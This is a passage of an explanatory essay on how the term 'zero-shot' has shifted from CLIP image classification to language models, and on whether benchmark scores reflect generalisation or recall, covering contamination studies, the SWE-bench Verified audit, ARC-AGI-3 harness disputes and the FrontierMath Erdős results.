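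CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a piece of text. During training, the networks receive a batch of N pictures with their N captions, which can be paired in N² ways. Training raises the similarity of the N correct pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. To classify a new picture, a user writes out the possible labels, for example "a photo of a zebra" and "a photo of a horse", and CLIP picks the label whose numbers are most similar to those of the picture:

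answer = the label k with the highest cos(image, text_k)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows in space. It is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A user can change the classes by typing different labels, without retraining the model.

CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly. An earlier system that had learned from 30 million Flickr photographs and their text reached 11.5% in 2016, according to OpenAI's *CLIP*. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.96% above. CLIP chose among 1,000 mostly familiar kinds of object, while the older methods behind the 0.96% figure chose among 20,000 kinds for which they had no labelled pictures.

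The broader meaning is arguably more useful to someone who wants to sort pictures but has no labelled examples. Success in this broader sense is weaker evidence that a model can handle something new, because nobody checked that the classes were absent from training. CLIP also did badly on some simple tests. It recognised 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection, which is worse than a very basic classifier trained on labelled digits.

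### Instructions without examples

Language models changed the meaning again. In 2019, OpenAI tested GPT-2 on tasks it had not been specifically trained for by giving it suitable text to continue. To get a summary, for example, the researchers put "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after an article. The 2020 paper on its successor, GPT-3, used "zero-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot" in their present sense, for the number of worked examples in the prompt.

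A zero-shot prompt might look like this:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: The soup was cold and the waiter had gone home.
Verdict:
```

The few-shot version of the same prompt adds some solved cases:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: Best dumplings in town.
Verdict: positive

Review: We waited an hour for a salad.
Verdict: negative

Review: Not cheap, but I'd go back tomorrow.
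Verdict: positive

Review: The soup was cold and the waiter had gone home.
Verdict:
```

The solved cases show the model that it should answer with a single lower-case word and that a complaint about price doesn't make a review negative. They probably teach it little about what a bad restaurant is like, because it could have learned that from thousands of reviews in its training data.

This task would be zero-shot in the 2009 sense only if the model had never been trained on labelled reviews of one of the two kinds, but the first prompt is zero-shot in the GPT-3 sense regardless of what the model was trained on.

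### Holding out whole kinds of task

Instruction tuning is a form of post-training on many tasks written as instructions, meant to make a model better at following new ones. It brought back part of the older protocol, because researchers have to test the model on tasks left out of its training to find out whether the method works. Leaving out single datasets is not enough, since a model trained on film reviews has already had most of the training it needs for restaurant reviews.

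In 2021, Google researchers building FLAN sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups by task, such as translation and sentiment analysis. To test performance on each group, they fine-tuned a model on the others. FLAN beat the somewhat larger GPT-3, also tested zero-shot, on 20 of 25 datasets. T0, a model from a large research collaboration in the same year, was trained without four kinds of task and then tested on them. It matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with about a sixteenth as many weights.

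Researchers have to decide which tasks count as the same kind. One of FLAN's groups tested whether one sentence follows from another, and a different group tested whether two sentences mean the same thing. Two sentences mean the same thing if each follows from the other, so practice at one task helps with the other. The FLAN researchers therefore left both groups out of training when they tested either. Other overlaps are harder to spot, and a different grouping might have given different scores.

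Holding out a group of tasks also controls only what the model sees during instruction tuning. The model was already pre-trained on a vast amount of internet text, which may well contain examples of the held-out task. The animal pictures raised a similar problem, but researchers could compare ten test animals with a list of 1,000 classes by hand. Nobody can check the whole training text of a language model that way.

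### What a zero-shot score can hide

Even if a prompt contains no examples, people may have used labelled examples to write it. With CLIP, changing the prompt from a bare label to "a photo of a {label}" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 different wordings added another 3.5 points. Some of the benefit comes from clarifying ambiguous labels such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. A person could think of these wordings without labelled pictures, but would need them to find out which wordings help.

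*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* acknowledges that the researchers repeatedly checked CLIP's scores on validation sets (labelled data set aside for development), often with thousands of examples, which someone in a true zero-shot situation would not have.

Little information passes from the labels to the system this way. If a researcher tries 64 prompts and keeps the best, the choice conveys at most six bits (2⁶ = 64), whereas ordinary training uses thousands of labels. But that choice can still raise accuracy by several points, often as much as the difference between two competing methods.

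Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, tested models without the extra labels, choosing prompts and settings using only the few examples a few-shot user would have. On average, the two selection methods they tried were only slightly better than choosing at random, and much worse than choosing with additional labelled examples. They concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated few-shot ability. The same objection should apply at least as strongly to zero-shot scores, because a zero-shot user has no examples with which to compare prompts.

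Related tasks in training can also raise a score, as they would have for FLAN if its researchers had left only one of the two overlapping groups out of training. The next section discusses how much of today's scores this explains.

The required answer format can make a zero-shot score too low. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly but gives only 60% of its answers in a form the scoring program accepts. If correctness and format are independent, it scores 48%. A few examples in the prompt might fix the format and raise the score to nearly 80%, even though the content of the answers is no more accurate than before.

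GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, are probably a case of this. It scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several. The examples made it clear that the answer should be exactly one word. With a single example, however, the score fell to 72.5%.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can either have the model write its answer or calculate which of the listed options it assigns the highest probability. The second method never produces an answer in the wrong format, so with four options, even random guessing would score about 25%. The same model can therefore get different zero-shot scores on the same questions, depending on which method is used.

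### How the term is used in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses the term in the broader senses. In *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025), CLIP compares the picture with descriptions of each class. This is fairly close to the 2009 method, except that a language model writes the descriptions and CLIP has probably seen most of the classes. The paper uses validation sets to compare two ways of combining the descriptions. Strictly speaking, choosing between them by those results would use labelled data, but this seems to be normal practice.

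With language models, "zero-shot" now usually means only that the prompt contained no examples. The choice of prompt can greatly affect scores. In PostTrainBench, for example, the base models' average score more than doubled with a few-shot prompt.

The number of examples in a prompt also doesn't reliably indicate how new a task is. An ARC puzzle is few-shot by the GPT-3 definition, but its rule is meant to be unfamiliar. A request for a sonnet about autumn is zero-shot, even though any large language model has trained on many sonnets.

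## Do zero-shot scores show generalisation or recall?

People disagree about whether a model is generalising or recalling when it solves new questions of a type that was common in its training data. These cases make up the large area between repeating a memorised answer, which is recall, and solving an entirely unfamiliar type of problem, which is generalisation.

### More examples, higher scores

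Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compared models' zero-shot scores with the contents of their training data. They studied ten CLIP models and 24 models that generate pictures from a description. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 sets of test tasks. Most were objects, such as "goldfish", but some were activities, such as "brushing teeth".

They then counted the examples of each concept in five training datasets of between 3 million and 400 million captioned pictures. One program searched the captions for the concept and another tagged the pictures, and an example counted only if both found the concept. Captions alone would have been unreliable, because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and picture shared none of the listed concepts.

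Accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line as the number of examples multiplied:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Suppose that b is 10 percentage points (an invented figure) and that a model whose training data contains 1,000 pictures of a concept recognises it 40% of the time. It would reach 50% with 10,000 pictures, 60% with 100,000 and 70% with a million. Going from 40% to 70% therefore takes a thousand times as many pictures, and the last ten points take 900,000 more.

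Models might score well on common concepts only because the training data contains near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took a dataset of 200 million pictures, removed the 50 million most similar to the test pictures, and analysed models trained on the rest. Accuracy fell considerably, but the straight-line relationship remained. On a new test of 290 rare concepts, such as the wormsnake, CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, though the gap seemed to shrink as models got larger.

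Udandarao and colleagues conclude that the models' success is not zero-shot generalisation. By the 2009 definition, they are right whenever the training data contained the class. But the results don't show recall either, because a model that recognises a new photograph of a goldfish after training on other goldfish has generalised to a new picture, though not to a new class. Rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. For example, even people find it difficult to tell a wormsnake from other snakes.

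### Datasets from before and after training

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, looked for a similar effect in language models. Developers often keep training data secret, so Li and Flanigan relied on dates. In principle, a model can't have trained on a dataset released after its developers collected their training data.

The study tested 12 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 16 classification tasks. It compared each score with the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. If 70% of the reviews in a test are positive, always answering "positive" scores 70%.

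Models beat this baseline significantly more often on datasets released before their training data was collected. In 51 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset was newer than the training data and the researchers couldn't get the model to produce examples of the task. Only one of these showed a significant improvement over the baseline. The newer datasets were apparently not harder, since models fine-tuned for each task did about as well on them as on the older ones.

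This is good evidence that release dates mattered, but weaker evidence that the models couldn't generalise. More than half of the 51 cases involve four early models with training data from 2020 or before. The open models also stayed close to the baseline on old datasets, so they may simply have been weak.

Finding examples of a task in the training data does not prove that they raised the score. Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA model, gained 14.6 points over LLaMA on a set of film reviews, and its fine-tuning data contained eight examples of that task. But it gained 24.2 points on CREPE, a dataset for which Li and Flanigan found no examples.

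Comparisons of this kind on newer models have given mixed results. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that every model with enough data was more accurate on questions whose outcomes were known before its training cutoff, by 5 points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 26 points for Claude Sonnet. On questions whose outcomes became known after every model's cutoff, Claude Opus dropped from second place to ninth. However, this kind of leak gives a model facts rather than practice at a task, so it can recall who won an election instead of predicting the result.

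*ReasoningWeekly* (2025) found no significant difference in models' scores on verbal puzzles from before and after December 2024, although the models had probably trained on transcripts of the older ones. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published research findings, compared scores on tasks from before and after the training cutoffs of o4-mini and GPT-5, at three levels of difficulty. The agents did better on the older tasks in three of the six comparisons, once by only 0.2 points. Both tests are small enough to miss a moderate effect.

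### How can researchers detect contamination?

Developers usually search the training data for text that overlaps with test items, such as a shared run of 13 words, but this misses rewordings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for "semantic duplicates", training examples that differ in wording from a test item but teach how to solve it. For instance, one test item asks for a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a program that did this with different variable names.

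Researchers searched all the post-training data and 1% of the pre-training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every item in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. All the standard filters together would have removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Even exact copies can get through. Olmo's data contained word-for-word copies of about half the test set of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, though Olmo's developers have since fixed this error.

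If the training data is secret, researchers can try a membership test, which uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether it trained on a given text. The model should have a low error on text it trained on, but also on any text made up of common phrases. One simple test, Zlib, therefore divides the model's error by the size of the text after ordinary file compression.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 membership tests on the Olmo 2 models. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the best test identified the training text about 68% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. That is far too unreliable to settle whether a model has seen a particular question.

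Some earlier tests had looked better because they were judged on an unfair comparison between training texts and other texts. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) examined six datasets used to evaluate such tests and found that the two groups differed so much in vocabulary that a program could tell them apart without using the model. For example, if the other texts are newer, a mention of a recent event shows that a text was not in the training data.

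*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for the poor results. A model that trains only once on each of a huge number of texts may retain little trace of any of them, and many outside texts share so much wording with the training data that the two are hard to tell apart. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that stronger tests can beat guessing, but they require training several comparison models, which is often too expensive.

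Comparing a test's release date with a model's training cutoff is easier, but the published cutoff usually covers only pre-training. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) discusses a physics exam from July 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a cutoff of January 2025, but Google released it in February 2026 and could have used the exam in post-training. A dataset can also leak before publication if its creators test it on a company's model.

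Another check is to change the wording, names or numbers in the test items. If the score drops sharply, the model probably relied on the original text, unless the new version is harder or less clear. If the score holds up, the model wasn't relying on the exact wording or details, but it may still have been trained on near-copies.

Rewriting questions can also hide a difference between scores on material released before and after a model's training cutoff. According to *Test of Time* (2025), models did worse on fill-in-the-blank questions about papers published after their cutoffs, but not on questions that a language model had written from the same papers. Similarly, a drop that others had reported on a programming benchmark disappeared when a language model rephrased the problems. So a steady score across the cutoff is weak evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated, at least if a language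 model wrote the questions.

Even when researchers can measure contamination, its effect on scores is hard to separate from that of ability. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had a contamination level of about 90% on a set of tax-law questions and answered 94.9% correctly. GPT-4.1 had a level of about 30% and answered 85.7% correctly. But Gemini 3 Pro is the newer and generally stronger model, and would probably have scored higher anyway.

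### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The Darwin Gödel Machine developed its agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults. The benchmark is contaminated, which raises scores, and has faulty tests, which lower them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives separate evidence for each problem.

Experienced engineers looked for faulty tests in 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one task's tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other problems.

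The 59.4% is a share of the 138 difficult tasks, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible without inside knowledge and all the others were fair, a model without such knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

The evidence of contamination began with GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

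OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked some of them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

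OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks each model remembered. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) does, based on an experiment in which people revealed each task description piece by piece and checked whether the model produced details it hadn't yet been given. Every model tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and could recall parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is probably more reliable, because someone who knows the software well could guess some of the missing details in a description.

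Some of this knowledge is useful outside the test, such as the release notes of popular software, but remembering the exact fix for a fault that somebody repaired years ago helps only on the benchmark. Contamination also distorts the Darwin Gödel Machine's results less than it distorts comparisons between models, because the first agent and the evolved one used the same frozen model and so had the same memorised material available.

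Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

### What does a model learn from near-copies?

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how contamination affects a model. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table shows the results for MBPP and for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories.

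| Fine-tuning | Items with copies in training | Other items | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

After training on exact copies of some MBPP items, the model gained 16.6 points on those items and only 2.4 on the others, so most of the gain looks like recall. On MuSR, it gained about 20 points on both the half covered in training and the half left out, so it must have learned something general about solving these stories. Some of that may have come from the worked solutions in the training data, which Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, had written.

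Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" if it reaches new items in the same benchmark but not a related benchmark. The MuSR results fit this description, but the model scored close to chance on the related benchmark, which may have been too hard to reveal an improvement. For MBPP, fine-tuning on semantic duplicates raised the score on a different set of programming problems by almost 12 points. Because the researchers controlled the fine-tuning data, this is fairly direct evidence that training on one set of problems can help with another.

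They also tested a more realistic amount of duplication, with four semantic duplicates of each copied item per 10,000 training examples. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the MuSR items that were not copied than they did after clean fine-tuning. But because 125 items were copied, 5% of the training examples were MuSR problems, which is probably a larger share than a single small benchmark would have in a real training run.

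### New combinations of familiar parts

A model can't recall a combination that its training data never contained. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests CLIP models on pictures and captions whose objects all appeared in the model's training data, but never all together. For example, a training set might contain thousands of pictures of toasters and thousands of pictures of canoes, but no picture with both.

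The models did about as well on new combinations of objects as on familiar ones when finding the right picture for a caption, and slightly worse when finding the right caption for a picture. The geometric mean of the objects' counts in the training data predicted the results. If there are 100 pictures of one object and a million of the other, the geometric mean is √(100 × 1,000,000) = 10,000, so a rare object lowers the expected score for the whole combination.

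The result limits what we can conclude from Udandarao and colleagues' concept counts. A model may need many examples of each object but not of every combination. The difference is large because 1,000 objects form almost 500,000 possible pairs. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies.

This recombination is modest, however. Wiedemer and colleagues note that a simple search program could find pictures with one object and keep those that also contain the other. It wouldn't need to determine whether the toaster is in the canoe or the canoe is on the toaster. In pictures with many objects, the full combination may also be new even if most of the pairs are common. A more direct test would be to train two models on the same pictures, but remove every picture with both a toaster and a canoe from one model's data.

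### Does it matter where the ability came from?

Someone who wants a contract summarised has little reason to care whether the model was trained on many other summaries. Developers can also try to include every common task in training, so that few users ask for something unfamiliar. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this as a fundamental objection to their project. They reply that developers should then say openly that they are not testing on unfamiliar tasks, and that even very good performance near the training data may not amount to the ability to handle something new.

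Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on what the score is for. A test full of familiar tasks is a reasonable guide to whether a model can do routine office work, but a poor guide to whether the model could carry out original research or overcome unforeseen obstacles, which the strong forms of self-design and self-replication require.

If high scores came mostly from recall, models should do much worse on equally difficult questions with no near-copies in the training data, and training on a test item should help only with that item. If models generalise, they should keep most of their accuracy on such questions, and training on one benchmark should raise their scores on related ones.

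The clearest evidence would come from training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes examples of a particular kind of task. If only the model trained with the examples succeeded at the task, the ability would depend on them. If both did about equally well, the model trained without them must have built the ability from other tasks. The experiment would be expensive, and researchers would have to find and remove reworded examples as well as exact copies. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, nobody has yet tried a true separation of training and test data.

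## How well do current systems do on tasks made to be new?

Researchers test existing models on tasks that the training data can't have contained. This is easier than training two models that differ only in whether they saw a given kind of task, which nobody has yet done.

### Keeping a test new

The simplest way to ensure that tasks are new to a system is to keep them secret. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's program for testing AI on advanced mathematics, includes several hundred unpublished problems. Secrecy is harder with a closed model, because testers have to send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to train on them.

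Testers can also use tasks written after the model was trained, or unpublished results. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved but never put online. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that for seven of the ten problems in the second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade. Thirty referees graded the 39 submissions by hand, and would have to do the same for every new system. Once the proofs are public, later models may train on them.

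An unsolved problem has no known solution for a model to memorise, so graders also have no answer key. Some tests, including Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, therefore use problems where a program can check a proposed answer, such as finding a graph with an unusual property. These programs are hard to get right, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their checkers might have missed correct solutions. Other tests require a formal proof, which a computer can check step by step.

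These precautions stop a model from recalling the answer, but they don't make the kind of task unfamiliar.

### New rules with worked examples

ARC-AGI-2, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles like those in the self-editing experiment. The solver sees pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

Here is an invented puzzle in that style. In the example pair, a strip along the top of each grid contains three small shapes: a blue one with one hole, a green one with two and a yellow one with three. Below the strip are several large shapes with holes, all grey in the first grid. In the second grid, each large shape has taken the colour of the small shape with the same number of holes. In the final grid, the small shape with one hole is red, so a solver who has learned "one hole means blue" gets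 the puzzle wrong.

ARC-AGI-2 is a few-shot test because its tasks include worked pairs. ARC Prize separates the scores it has verified from those that developers report themselves, which are often based on different tasks and prompts.

OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. By December, ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% for a system by the company Poetiq that used Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers, at about $30 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

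### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a set of small turn-based games. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player gets no worked examples and isn't told the rules or the goal, so has to work them out by trying actions and seeing what changes on the board. ARC Prize publishes 25 demonstration games and keeps others private for the official scores.

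The score also depends on how many actions the player takes. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the baseline is 40, a model that completes the level in 400 actions gets less credit than one that takes 40, so blind trial and error is a poor strategy.

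Every model tested at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 scored below 1%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Two newer models scored lower, GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Scores rose quickly in the summer. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and became the first verified model to solve a whole game. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts the cost of the full test at close to $20,000. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that there was only time to test it at its second-highest reasoning setting, so its best possible score may be higher. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

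The models' notes show some of their methods. Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Astra invented a shorthand for each game. One of its notes, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", means that on turn 5 the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

### Why did Astra score both 62.7% and 99.9%?

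On the day Astra came out, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for it, on games from the same set but with a different harness.

With the Standard harness, the model loses its earlier reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it keeps its reasoning between requests, in a form the testers can't read, and condenses the older parts of a long conversation. A model could still win a game using only its notes, but it would probably do better if it kept its reasoning.

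ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of the model's reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
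| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Even with the reasoning effort set to none, the adapter run beat the best Standard run by 34 points, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. For Astra, memory therefore mattered far more than the reasoning setting. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same setting, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens overall and finished 3.66 times faster, presumably because the model didn't have to reconstruct its plans after every move.

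ARC Prize treats Astra's Standard score, 62.7%, as the comparable one because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large increase.

The dispute had begun in July, when OpenAI objected to Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its context raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on those games. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve all the games presumably means that at least one person solved each game, not that everyone did. ARC Prize replied in The Decoder's *OpenAI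 claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. It has since decided to publish both kinds of score, with labels.

That seems sensible. The Standard score is better for ranking models, and the adapter score is closer to what customers get, since they can switch these memory features on. Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter contains any information about the games, so Astra still had to discover the rules.

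Critics have also objected that OpenAI's rivals couldn't use the adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as proprietary and reports a complaint that the score relies on "heavy prompt optimization". The objection about access is much weaker now, because rivals have since come close to OpenAI's score without the adapter. In November, ARC Prize listed 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The complaint about prompt optimization doesn't fit ARC Prize's account, in which the harnesses differ in what the model remembers.

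OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes it as the first model to do so and adds that users were still reporting faults. These newer figures aren't comparable with Astra's 62.7%. ARC Prize's results page doesn't name a harness, but it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the adapter score.

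### Problems that nobody had solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and 652 of those in Thomas Bloom's online catalogue were still open in August 2026. The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose as the most interesting and difficult.

One of the problems is about colouring every point of an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the smallest number of colours is 5, 6 or 7, but not which. The benchmark includes a separate conjecture for each of the three values, so proving one of them would settle all three.

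The agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). It found a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

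Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different harnesses. These don't count towards the score, but they help show how much of it was luck.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
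| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its official score doesn't look like a fluke. Every success on the other three solved problems cost more than $300, so a higher limit would probably have raised the score somewhat. But most of the remaining problems also got between two and five attempts each, 172 in total, and all of those failed. The whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Almost all of that went on failed attempts, and no single success cost more than $1,384.

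A model can find the mathematical argument and still fail the test, because it also has to write the argument in Lean. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. The Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The count includes solutions by people or AI systems at any cost, so it can't be read as a benchmark score of 25%. Epoch can drop the solved problems when it compares later models that may have trained on the solutions.

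A correct proof of an open problem may contain little that is new. Adamczewski and Bloom write that such proofs often combine known techniques, and that a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple variations on well-known methods. Bloom chose these 68 problems partly to avoid such cases, and expects most of their solutions to contain important new ideas.

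### Adaptation or practice?

The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence that models can adapt to something new within a game. The official games are not public, and a model that only remembered other games would not know what a button does in these. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline leaves out everyone who gave up, so Astra was compared with the more successful players.

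ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models learned to finish the games, but now says it was wrong. It calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that the model has human-level general intelligence. It also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model saturates the test, which is compatible with ARC Prize's view if the claim is taken to be only about the test.

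Sceptics can reply that models may have become good at ARC-style tasks in particular. ARC Prize publishes hundreds of grid puzzles as well as the 25 games, and developers can generate as many similar ones as they like. In the self-editing experiment described earlier, a very small model became much better at ARC puzzles after training on rotated and flipped copies of the examples. How much of this kind of training the leading models received isn't public.

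The scores on the two tests fit this suspicion. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.55% as late as November. If a high score on ARC-AGI-2 reflected a general ability to handle novelty, we would expect higher scores on ARC-AGI-3. The comparison is a little unfair, because forgetting matters in a long game and hardly at all in a single puzzle. But even with memory, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games.

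An experiment by the software company Agno shows how much experience with the same games can help. In Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15% on its first run through the public games and 100% on two of three later runs. It took 9,422 actions on the first run and 7,189 on the last. Grok 4.6 scored 89.31% when it started with Sol's notes, but its official score on the unpublished games is 2.11%. The notes can't explain all of that difference, because Agno also used its own harness, and Sol's score on its first run was already far above the 38.3% that OpenAI had reported.

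Other custom harnesses have produced large gains. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes one that reached 63.1% on the public games in May 2026, when models without such help were still below 1% on the official test. Another, which divided the work among six agents with fixed roles, scored 38.1%. People who build a harness can study the public games and may build some of their understanding of how such games work into it, so these scores are weaker evidence of what the models can do on their own.

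Better results came with more spending on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025 and on the Erdős problems. Astra's best Standard run on ARC-AGI-3, however, was also its cheapest, probably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses, so the $18,800 spent on the 99.9% run would still have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

Current systems seem able to work out unfamiliar rules, but it is unclear how far this ability extends beyond these test formats. The best check would be to give today's models a new kind of test on the day it is released, before developers can prepare for it. ARC Prize is working on its next benchmark, and the first scores on it should be more informative than another 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

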